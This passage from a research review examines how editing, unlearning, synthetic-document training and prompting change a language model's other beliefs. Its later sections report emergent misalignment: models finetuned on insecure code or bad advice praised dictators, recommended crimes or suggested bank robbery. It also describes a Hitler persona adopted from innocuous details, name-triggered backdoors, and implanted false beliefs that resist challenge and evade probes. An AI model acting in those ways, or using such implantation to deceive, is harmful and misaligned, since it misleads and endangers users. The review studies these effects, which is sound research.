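The model had probably memorized the third kind of statement instead of deriving it. With 400 possible workplaces and 40 possible towns, a model that used the rule would need to store very little extra for the towns. But Iofinova and Alistarh found that a model of this size could learn only about 80,000 subjects, compared with 120,000 when there were no dependent facts. A rough calculation gives a similar number for pure memorization. Each subject has six facts with 400 possible answers each, which take about 52 bits to store, and six dependent facts with 40 possible answers each, which take another 32. A model that can store 52 bits for each of 120,000 subjects could store 84 bits for about 74,000. So the missing edges seem to describe the model accurately.

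In a second experiment, Iofinova and Alistarh gave every subject two relations that always matched, each with two possible values. ROME changed the edited fact every time and the matching fact 90% of the time. A belief graph would mostly recover this true dependence, but it couldn't show whether the model inferred one fact from the other or stored both as one. The link was also easy to break, since the model's answers to the second relation hardly changed when the researchers fine-tuned all its weights to give the same answer to the first for every subject.

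In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed that edits can have the right logical consequences if the model has learned to make those inferences. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, with eight relations such as husband, mother and son. For half of the families, they left the father and mother relations out of the training data, so the model could answer questions about who someone's parents were only by inference. They trained 27 models with 206 million parameters each, varying the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

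All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. The models trained with little weight decay did badly on the missing facts. This is an example of the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer questions about B. With more weight decay, some models got nearly all the missing facts right, while others with the same settings still failed.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned part of one layer to change who a woman's husband was. The direct edit almost always worked in both kinds of model. In the models that could infer missing facts, the edit usually also changed the father of her children to the new husband, and made her his wife. In the other models, these changes almost never happened. The first group also had fewer changes in unrelated facts.

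The successful models represented each relation as a matrix. With s and o for the hidden states of two people, the score

s · M · o

was high if the relation held between them. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gave roughly the matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave roughly the matrix for "father". How well this structure fitted a model's hidden states accounted for about 94% of the variation in how well edits spread to the facts that followed from them. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the models fell into two groups, and a large gap between two groups produces a strong correlation by itself. It also doesn't show that the matrices cause the changes, since the same training may produce both.

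Still, the comparison between the two kinds of model is good evidence that missing edges can reflect what a model has failed to learn, since both had the same architecture and were edited with the same method. It is unclear how far this applies to large pretrained models, whose training data is much less orderly.

### Which beliefs should change

The family experiment also shows that the right answer depends on assumptions. In its world, a child's father is always the mother's husband, so giving a woman a new husband should change her children's father. In the real world, a woman can remarry and her children's father stays the same. The same edit should therefore produce an edge in the experiment's world but not in the real one, and we can't tell from the edit alone which world is meant.

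*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* traces this difficulty to a long-standing problem in philosophy and illustrates it with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects remain unseen. If someone has seen every object but one, and every raven they saw was black, learning that the last object is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain, the apple is almost no evidence. Whether a belief about an apple should have an edge to a belief about ravens therefore depends on a third belief, about how many objects remain unseen. To judge whether an edited model has responded sensibly, researchers would first have to find out what else it believes.

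An edit can also be consistent with many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, Canadian, or from somewhere else. Even in the circular orders, where the rules are exact, an edit can leave some of its consequences undetermined. Suppose five neighbouring entities are in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and an edit says that 3 comes directly after 1. Moving 3 gives 0, 1, 3, 2, 4, whereas moving 1 gives 0, 2, 1, 3, 4. Both are consistent with the edit, but only the second changes the answer to "What comes after 0?"

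Part of the trouble is that an edit comes without context. An edit that puts Seattle's Space Needle in London, for example, includes no source or supporting evidence. The model should draw different conclusions about Seattle's history if someone moved the tower than if the records were wrong and it was never there.

The researchers settled these questions for the Bayesian standard by assuming that occupation depends on education, and they acknowledge that they did not infer this structure from the data. Their formula for education counts only statements about education, although learning that Green is an architect would normally make it more likely that he studied architecture. The correct belief graph depends on how one interprets an edit, even when the researchers wrote the facts themselves. If an edit is new evidence about the world, the graph should have edges in both directions between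 education and occupation. If it describes a change to one fact, as when Green switches careers, only the edge from education to occupation makes sense.

### What edits recovered

An observer who saw only the side effects of ROME edits to Takahashi and colleagues' models could group many of the facts by subject and, for the uneven graph, roughly rank the subjects by how many facts each had. The observer could not tell the three circular orders apart or discover that a person's workplace determines where they live. Side effects revealed shared subjects and connectedness much better than they revealed logical consequence. The main exceptions are the twin relations, which the model may have stored together, and the family models that had learned to make the inference.

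The shared-subject result may not hold for other editing methods, because Takahashi and colleagues tested only ROME, and the rank-one edits to the Wikidata model mostly left the subject's other facts unchanged. The missing consequences were more consistent, appearing in two sets of facts and with several methods. But the models had at most 83 million parameters, and the researchers who built the Wikidata test suggest a larger model might do better.

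Single-token names also avoid some problems that real names cause. The models of random facts and circular orders never had to combine several tokens to work out which entity a name referred to. In GPT-J, Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1 have identical keys in the first layer because their names end in the same token. That couldn't happen in these models because each entity had its own token. These differences may partly explain why facts about other subjects survived so well in Takahashi and colleagues' experiments. With ordinary names, more of the false edges might join different subjects.

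None of these five studies reports a full belief graph with counts of correct, missed and false edges. Such a test would take little compute, because the family world has only 30,000 training facts. Researchers could edit a random sample of them in models that make the inferences and in models that don't. Comparing the resulting graphs would show how well the method distinguishes a model that uses a dependence from one that has memorized the same facts.

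## How the graph depends on the editing method

Most of the experiments with invented facts used a single kind of edit, so they don't show whether changing the same belief another way would produce the same edges. Different editing methods should give similar graphs if the edges describe how a model's beliefs depend on one another, but different graphs if the edges mainly describe the methods.

Two methods can also produce similar graphs for reasons unrelated to how the model's beliefs depend on one another. In the earlier example, where 10% of facts are fragile and no fact affects another, about 72% of the edges would recur under a second method that made the same facts fragile. Methods that alter the same weights may also produce the same errors. Agreement between ROME and MEMIT is therefore weaker evidence about the model than agreement between ROME and adding a sentence to the prompt.

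### One edit, several editors

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* compares several editing methods on two example edits. The first moves a basketball player from the Cleveland Cavaliers to the Los Angeles Lakers. Every method changed the player's team and left his nationality alone, but ROME and MEMIT also made the model name the Lakers as the team that drafted him, and only JNO updated both the city he plays in and his home arena. After the second edit, which corrects the creator of *Attack on Titan*, only the model edited with ROME got the name of the story's creatures wrong. The paper uses these cases to illustrate JNO's advantages, so they show that an inferred edge can depend on the editing method, but not how often it does.

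Methods also differ in how many edges they produce. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to repeat their edits to facts arranged in circles. Correcting one of the model's mistakes lowered accuracy on other facts by about 7 points, compared with about 22 for ROME. Moving an answer two steps lowered it by about 50 points, compared with 67 for ROME. Under both methods, moving an answer further lowered accuracy more, so the two graphs would have a similar pattern but very different densities.

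*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests a reason why ROME and MEMIT might agree with each other. It finds that edits made with either method work through overattention, meaning that the model attends too strongly to the edited subject. A mask that switches off a small set of weights, trained on a few edits, can undo edits to quite different facts and restore the original answers. Earlier research had identified overattention as a cause of changes in unrelated facts. Overattention could therefore produce the same edge under both methods even if the two beliefs don't depend on each other.

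In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two less similar methods, AlphaEdit and an unlearning method called ReLearn. They tested both on 13 models, using facts in a hierarchy that runs from broad concepts to specific details. Unlearning normally removes knowledge, but they trained ReLearn to replace the old answer with a new one, so both methods aimed at the same change. AlphaEdit tended to disturb related facts that should have stayed the same, while ReLearn tended to leave old answers in place. On open-ended questions, they report unwanted spreading rates of 35% for editing and 15% for unlearning, and incomplete forgetting rates of 20% for editing and 35% for unlearning.

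Their multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. With ten training examples, Llama 3 8B scored 25% after editing and 16.7% after unlearning, but guessing among four options would also give 25%. A score below that may just mean the model kept its old answer. The paper is also inconsistent about where editing spreads most, naming higher levels of the hierarchy in one place and lower levels in another. Because all its results are averages, two methods with the same score could have changed different facts.

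### Ripple curves

The largest comparison of methods concerns unlearning. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how the damage from removing a subject varies with distance from that subject. They count any unintended change in related knowledge as a ripple effect, even if no formal relation connects the facts.

Let U(c) be a model's accuracy on questions about topic c. The loss on that topic is

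Δ(c) = U_before(c) − U_after(c)

and the ripple curve for a target topic t is

R(x) = average of Δ(c) over all topics c at distance x from t

If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 50% on the topics nearest the target and from 80% to 75% on distant ones, the curve starts at 30 points and declines to 5. The definition allows any measure of distance, including the number of steps between two topics in a database of facts.

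Rinberg and colleagues built their test in four steps:

1. A language model reads each question in an existing test and names its topic.
2. A search system finds the 1,000 English Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to that topic.
3. The language model extracts facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions about them.
4. The original and the modified model answer the questions, and the researchers average the losses at each distance.

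The study began with 1,273 questions about hazardous biology, a subject developers often try to remove from models. These gave 584 topics and 352,961 distinct questions. The study measured distance using either the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the articles or an article's rank in the search results.

Rank is a rough measure of distance from the target. In a subject with many articles, the 400th result may still be closely related to the target, while in a sparse one the 50th may be off topic. A word with two meanings, such as "mole", can also bring in articles from an unrelated field. When Rinberg and colleagues asked people which of two topics was closer to a target, they agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time if one topic was very near and the other far away, but no more often than chance if both were far away. The curves are therefore more reliable over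 broad ranges of distance than from one rank to the next.

The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All eight did the most damage near the target, and accuracy generally recovered with distance, but the pattern varied by method. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly. GradDiff and TAR caused steep losses at every distance. GradDiff raises the model's error on the material to forget while keeping it low on other material, and TAR trains the model to resist attempts to restore what it has lost. Earlier evaluations of the same modified models had found little damage because they used a general exam that doesn't separate near topics from far ones.

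A method's curve also depended on when training stopped. With RMU, which disrupts the model's hidden states on the unwanted subject, accuracy fell steadily during training, while with ELM it dropped sharply and then partly recovered. A belief graph would presumably also vary with the stopping point, so a description of "the graph under fine-tuning" is incomplete without the number of training steps.

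The models did much worse on the original 1,273 questions than on questions about the nearest topics. Rinberg and colleagues infer that unlearning mostly suppresses particular wordings and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. If so, a graph built from one wording per belief could show a belief as lost when the model would still express it if the question were worded differently.

### What the curves leave out

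Rinberg and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B to find out whether the curves came from Llama 3 or from the unlearning methods. The curves were nearly identical across models, with about the same size near the target and the same rate of recovery. They conclude that a ripple curve depends on the unlearning method and not on the base model.

The evidence for this is narrower than "four model families" suggests, because only ELM was tested on all four models. RMU was tested on two, and the other six methods only on Llama 3. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral, so ELM's curves come from only three separately pretrained models.

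Similar curves also don't imply similar graphs. Suppose ten topics lie at the same distance from the target, and two models each forget three of them. Their curves agree at that distance whether they forget the same three topics or six different ones. If each model forgot three at random, they would have an average of 0.9 in common. Similar graphs can also produce different curves. If one method does twice as much damage as another, their curves will differ even if both rank the topics in the same order of damage.

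The distances are uncertain because each method removed the whole subject at once. An article can be far from one of the 584 topics and close to another, and the average question appears at nearly eight different distances. Some of the damage that appears far from one topic may therefore come from removing a closer one. To estimate the edges of a belief graph even roughly, the researchers would have to remove one topic at a time.

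The answer key may also have influenced the curves. The right answer is C for 44.1% of the questions and A for 10.2%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the losses, since the original and modified models answer the same questions. But if two unlearning methods both leave a model guessing, one that pushes its guesses towards C will seem to do less damage than one that pushes them towards A.

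Finally, unlearning removes a topic rather than changing a belief. After an edit, researchers can check whether the model gives the answers that follow from the new belief. Unlearning supplies no new belief, so they can't make this check. A ripple curve shows how many correct answers the model lost, but not whether it lost them because they were derived from the removed knowledge, because they were stored with it, or because the model was damaged more generally.

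RippleBench is good evidence that the editing method matters, since eight methods gave eight different curves on one model. Its evidence that the model doesn't matter is weaker, because models trained on similar text may organize their knowledge in similar ways. The model did matter among Kim and colleagues' family models, where the same kind of edit spread to entailed facts in some but not in others.

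### Changing a belief by training on documents

Synthetic document finetuning is much closer to how a model first learns facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared it with AlphaEdit and prompting. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible claims about recent events, and others, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

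For each fact, they started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact was true. They then used it in three ways:

- For document training, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each that took the fact for granted. The researchers trained Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.
- For prompting, another model wrote 20 prompts meant to convince Llama of the fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
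- For AlphaEdit, they turned each clause of the description into a separate edit.

The researchers used three kinds of question to test whether the new belief affected others. For one false fact, that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. A language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, leaving out ambiguous answers.

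Document training and prompting both changed most of these answers, except for the least plausible facts, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to. The same belief in the same model would therefore have an edge to the maintenance budget under document training and prompting, but probably not under AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit may have failed partly because these facts were hard to write as triples. Short edits left out the context that connects one claim to another, and long ones gave noisy representations of the subject. Generating more versions of each edit didn't help consistently.

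The researchers challenged the model's new belief by telling it that it had learned something false, asking it to find errors in a text that assumed the belief was true, and having another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the belief, while document-trained models usually kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. In a test on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, making the model reason for up to 1,200 tokens had almost no effect, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

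The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect false statements from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes classified most implanted facts as false. But among the facts implanted by training on documents, they missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

After training on English documents, Llama also gave answers that fitted the false fact as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. A graph made this way might therefore not need the separate nodes for each language that Qin and colleagues' edits to Baichuan suggested. But Baichuan is an older and smaller model, so the method may not be the only cause of the difference.

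Two further results complicate any graph made this way. First, the probability the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well edited models adopted a false fact, so a belief could have more outgoing edges just because its new value was more plausible to begin with. Second, some inserted beliefs appeared only in certain contexts. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

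### Collateral changes from document training

As a side effect, models trained only on the synthetic documents brought up the implanted fact where it didn't belong. One model that had learned a false story about a drug's approval mentioned the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by adding ordinary web pages to the training data and by starting every synthetic document with a marker that the model didn't learn to produce. The model could then associate the subject with the marker instead of bringing it up everywhere.

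*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined the same problem in the hidden states. Training on fewer documents or adding unrelated text reduced the bias towards the implanted fact, but also affected how strongly the model believed it. The number of collateral edges therefore depends on training details as well as the general editing method.

A smaller experiment measured individual beliefs before and after document training. It used Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and three of the least plausible false facts: wrong instructions for baking a cake, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and mathematical results that depend on location. For each fact, the test included 20 statements that the fact would make more likely, their 20 negations, and 20 unrelated control statements. For example, the discovery of a dwarf planet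 would make it more likely that school science curricula had changed. A linear probe estimated how true each statement seemed to the model. The table shows the average change in that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and implanted fact | The fact itself | Statements it makes likelier | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cake baking | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| 3B, dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
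| 3B, mathematics | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| 8B, cake baking | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 8B, dwarf planet | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| 8B, mathematics | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, estimates for related statements rose for all three facts, and estimates for negations fell for two, the reverse of the negation error that Qin and colleagues found with ROME and MEMIT. But its estimates for control statements also changed. In the larger model, estimates for control statements mostly held steady, but those for related statements rose for only one fact. The smaller model's graph would have more true edges and more false ones than the larger model's.

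However, the probe doesn't measure belief very reliably. In the smaller model, it gave the false claim about the dwarf planet a score of 0.94 before any training, so the score had little room to rise. Document training also narrowed the gap between the scores of plainly true and plainly false statements, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 in the larger model. Training on mathematical reasoning narrowed it to 0.75, so a change of subject matter may account for part of the effect. If all scores move towards the middle, low ones rise and high ones fall regardless of what the statements mean, and the statements with the most extreme scores did change most. The control statements showed no such trend, which suggests that a general shift towards the middle isn't the whole explanation.

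### Changing a belief through the prompt

An ordinary prompt produces a shallow belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to deepen it. They trained Qwen3-8B on nearly 500,000 documents about 1,025 facts, placing a short statement of the relevant fact before each document, so the model learned to write as though the statement were true. They then gave it statements of false facts that it had never seen in training.

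Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without attributing it to the prompt. In one test, 30% of the original model's responses acted on the fact, but only 8% did so without attributing it to the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

The trained model answered questions about consequences nearly as well as models trained on 10,000 documents about the one fact, except for events after its training data ended. One question about consequences asked how far above sea level Canada's capital was, where a statement had put the capital, supposedly New York City, in the Himalayas. The trained model was more likely than the document-trained ones to give up its belief when a user insisted that it was wrong.

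Sutradhar and Roger also examined the hidden states with a Jacobian lens, which translates them into the words they make more likely. When processing a false statement, the original model often produced words such as "false" and "incorrect" under the lens, but the trained model rarely did, so it doesn't seem to have been merely acting as if the statement were true. A further stage of training that penalized any mention of the prompt raised the belief rate but made it a less reliable measure, because the model may only have learned to stop citing its source.

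Separate models, each trained on documents about one false fact, became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. The model that was given its facts in the prompt kept most of this ability. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed for either kind of model, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the difference.

The table compares the main ways of changing a belief.

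| Method | Entailed changes | Collateral changes |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | Often missing, especially if the question doesn't name the edited subject | Often in other facts about the same subject |
| Training on documents | Common in the 70B model, even several steps from the fact | Unprompted mentions of the fact; weaker separation of true from false and real from fictional |
| Ordinary prompt | Common, but often lost under challenge | Some errors on independent facts while the prompt is present |
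| Prompt, after training on many other facts | Nearly as common as with documents on some tests | Little loss of the ability to tell real from fictional |

These results come from different models and different questions. Slocum and colleagues compared three methods on the same model, but only for changes that should follow from the fact. They measured unwanted mentions only for document training. The table therefore can't show which method has the best ratio of entailed to collateral changes.

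### Whether the documents already contain the consequences

The side effects of document training may not come from inference, because the documents may state them directly. Slocum and colleagues' descriptions of each false world include its likely implications, and the documents build on those descriptions. If some of the documents about baking at 450°F mention that ovens wear out faster, the training has changed two beliefs directly, so an edge from baking temperature to oven wear would not be evidence that the model derives one from the other. Documents about a new dwarf planet might well mention changes to textbooks likewise.

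Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to write them. More variety made little difference to answers to direct questions about the fact but greatly improved answers to related ones. They conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the fact with the rest of its knowledge. But diverse documents probably also mention more of the fact's consequences, so the result fits the objection equally well.

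Sutradhar and Roger's experiment is better evidence against it. No training document mentioned the new facts, so the model must have worked out their consequences from the statement in the prompt and what it already knew. But this shows only that a model trained to elaborate on such statements can make the inference. The original model may still have stored both answers separately.

As a control, researchers could list 40 consequences of a false fact in advance, choose 20 at random, and remove every passage from the documents that states or strongly hints at them. If the model's answers about these 20 changed as often as its answers about the other 20, direct teaching couldn't explain the edges. If only its answers about the other 20 changed, most of the apparent inference would be memorization.

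Some of the withheld questions should require a fact that the documents don't contain. For example, if the documents give temperatures only in Fahrenheit, the model would have to convert 450°F to answer that cakes bake at about 232°C. The researchers should also train a copy on the same number of documents about baking at the true temperature, 350°F. This would be equivalent to a sham edit, and any answers that changed would be due to training on so much text about cakes. Slocum and colleagues implanted true facts for a similar purpose in their test with probes, but none of these studies reports a test with withheld consequences.

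### Agreement edge by edge

No published study appears to have used several editing methods to build belief graphs of the same model and measured how many edges the graphs share. RippleBench and *KnowledgeSmith* compare averages, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects* gives only individual cases. The central prediction, that a real dependence should appear however the belief is changed, is therefore largely untested.

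Researchers could also test this by running a 300-fact experiment, like the one that could test CLaRE and GradSim, with ROME, document training and a statement in the prompt. They would need to use the same new answers for all three methods and, as far as possible, stop each edit at the same level of confidence. At Slocum and colleagues' cost of about $80 per fact, the documents would cost about $24,000, or $4,800 with the cheaper model they mention, while the prompt would cost almost nothing.

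They would then remove the effects of strength and fragility, as before, and correlate what remained. Two noisy measurements can't agree perfectly even if they reflect the same thing, so they would also have to run each method twice. If r_AB is the correlation between methods A and B, and r_AA and r_BB are the correlations between repeated runs of each, the estimated correlation without noise is

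r = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB)

For example, if results from ROME and document training correlate at 0.45, and repeated runs correlate at 0.8 for ROME and 0.7 for document training, the correlation corrected for noise is 0.60. Without the repeated runs, the researchers might mistake noise for a disagreement between methods.

Disagreements between the methods would also be informative. Pairs that moved together under ROME and document training but not under the prompt would be good candidates for shared storage, since only the first two methods change the weights. Pairs that moved together under the prompt and document training but not under ROME might be real dependences that ROME cannot reach, provided the documents hadn't stated the second fact.

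## What side effects have shown about how models work

Belief graphs have so far revealed little about how models work, because nobody knows which of their edges to trust. Narrow fine-tuning has revealed more. In several experiments, researchers trained a model on one kind of answer and found large, consistent changes in its answers on unrelated subjects. These changes affect a model's behaviour as well as its beliefs, but they raise the same question of why changing one answer changes another.

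### Links nobody had listed

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of such answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but 6% on 48 that they had registered in advance.

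A control experiment makes it unlikely that general damage to the model explains the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security course. Most of the misalignment disappeared, although the model had trained on nearly the same answers.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight kinds of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice in the same areas did not. One model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

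Later in 2025, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues reported a similar effect on a model's apparent beliefs about the date. They trained GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

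The effect was much weaker in open-weight models, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) strengthened it in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael received outdated bird names. At most 10% of the models' answers to Michael's general questions then sounded like the nineteenth century. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which users with other names received current bird names, the rate for Michael rose to 72% for Qwen and 77% for Gemma, while the rate for other users stayed low. Whether a graph has an edge from bird names to inventions can therefore depend on what else the model learned at the same time and on the user's name in the probe.

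People are not good at anticipating such links. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for datasets with unexpected effects and found 6,575. In a test on 64 datasets, machine learning researchers predicted the effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Many answers, one shared variable

Training a model on outdated bird names can also change what it says about telegraphs, even though facts about birds imply nothing about telegraphs. The usual explanation is that the model's answers about both depend on an assumption about who is speaking, and when. Outdated bird names make a nineteenth-century speaker more likely, and such a speaker would also think of the telegraph as new. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate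 many characters during its initial training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

Under this explanation, weak evidence can add up quickly. Suppose the initial odds that the speaker is from the nineteenth century are 1 to 999, and that each outdated name is ten times as likely to come from such a speaker as from a modern one. After four names, the odds are about 10 to 1. Training doesn't have to follow the rules of probability, but another experiment in *Weird Generalization* is consistent with this explanation. Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identified him, but the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.

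When a model derives one fact from another, the edges in its belief graph should run mainly from premise to conclusion, as from Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to his country's currency. Answers about bird names and inventions instead share a variable, the time period the model assumes, and neither is a premise for the other. Training on either could shift the assumed period, which would then shift answers about the other. The graph would have edges in both directions between many of the answers that depend on the period, but no node for the period itself.

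A shared variable would produce the same rank-one pattern of side effects as strong edits and fragile facts. Before subtracting that pattern, researchers should check whether the probes that move most have something in common.

Hidden states provide more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many features, each usually active on a particular kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, and added each one to the hidden states of the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misalignment. The feature that caused misalignment most effectively, which they called the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Subtracting it from the hidden states of misaligned models made them behave better.

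Misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of it from a model that had trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Health advice probably couldn't do this if the insecure code had changed hundreds of answers separately. But a single variable doesn't explain everything, because Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but not give more false answers, whereas a feature associated with satire did lead to false answers.

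Nadaf tested whether the shared variable exists before any harmful training, using a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model read the same responses after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences between the hidden states gave a small set of directions that overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed these directions from the hidden states throughout training on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the first set of directions to the original model, without any harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

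The model did not learn the bad advice, so removing the directions may have blocked the learning itself and not only its generalization. This makes the result weaker evidence for a shared variable than it would be if the model had still learned the advice. Betley and colleagues' control also failed to replicate on this model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code in an educational setting.

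Nadaf's gradient measurements are relevant to the shared-storage explanation. The first training step on insecure code would make misaligned answers more likely, and slightly more so than the first step on the educational version. But the gradient for ordinary, harmless chat overlapped more with the gradient for misaligned answers (a cosine of 0.023, compared with 0.019 for the insecure code), so measuring gradient overlap before training wouldn't have identified the harmful data.

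If one variable controls behaviour in several areas, the rates in those areas should rise and fall together in a predictable way. Let z be a model's general tendency to give unsafe advice, and suppose it gives an unsafe answer whenever z plus some random noise exceeds a threshold. If p is the rate of unsafe answers in an area and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

Φ⁻¹(p_medical) = a₁ + b₁z and Φ⁻¹(p_DIY) = a₂ + b₂z

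Eliminating z gives a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(p_DIY) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_medical), with β = b₂ / b₁

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues found lines of this kind in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026). They trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one area and measured the same behaviour in others, varying the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. For each of 14 pairs of areas, a single line fitted the results from all five models well (R² of at least 0.9). They didn't derive the line from a shared variable, and other mechanisms could produce it. For instance, training on medical questions might spill over to DIY questions in a fixed proportion because the two share weights.

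*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment that manipulated the assumed speaker directly. The researchers first trained a model to write under a special prompt, such as one for a "Competitor" persona, just as it would under its default prompt. They then taught it an undesirable behaviour under the special prompt. In all nine conditions, the behaviour spread more widely than it did without the first stage. For cheating on tasks under the Competitor prompt, a measure of how far the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt was 34.6 points without the first stage and 2.0 with it. Teaching a model the same behaviour can therefore have narrow or broad side effects, depending on how closely the model associates the speaker in training with the one in the probe.

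### Checking an edge from inside the model

An edit can suggest that a model computes v from u, but a better test is to change the model's representation of u while it is answering v, leaving the weights alone. Suppose u is DiCaprio's citizenship and v is the currency of his country. The test could go as follows:

1. Ask the model for the currency of DiCaprio's country and of Kate Winslet's, and record the hidden states.
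2. Find the part of the hidden state that represents citizenship, for example by comparing the average states for many American and many British people.
3. Ask about DiCaprio again, but replace the American part with the British one as the model processes his name.
4. Check whether the answer changes from the dollar to the pound.
5. Repeat the test with other countries, and with random changes of the same size.

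Swapping only part of the hidden state should change the model's answer about the currency but not its answer about DiCaprio's birth year. Replacing the whole hidden state would be less informative, because it would bring in all the model's information about Winslet.

Researchers can also measure how much of the answer depends on the swapped part. Let m be the log-probability of "pound" minus that of "dollar". Then

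share = (m_swapped − m_DiCaprio) / (m_Winslet − m_DiCaprio)

If m is −4 for DiCaprio, +4 for Winslet and +2 after the swap, the share is 6/8, or 75%. The other 25% may come from a direct association between DiCaprio and the dollar. Even a large share isn't conclusive, because an artificial hidden state might activate a route the model doesn't normally use.

Researchers have found real dependences this way in multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine two or more facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model represented Texas internally before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the answer came partly from combining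 the two facts and partly from a direct association between the cities.

Models don't always work through the intermediate step of a two-step question. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" They checked whether the model recalled Stevie Wonder internally, and whether strengthening that recall brought its answer closer to the one it gave when asked directly about his mother. They found evidence of both steps in more than 80% of cases for some types of question, but on average only the evidence for the first step was strong.

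Timing may explain some of the failures. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found that models often identify the intermediate person or place in the earlier layers and look up the second fact in later ones. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain what the second step needs. When the researchers copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue, it could answer up to 66% of the questions it had got wrong.

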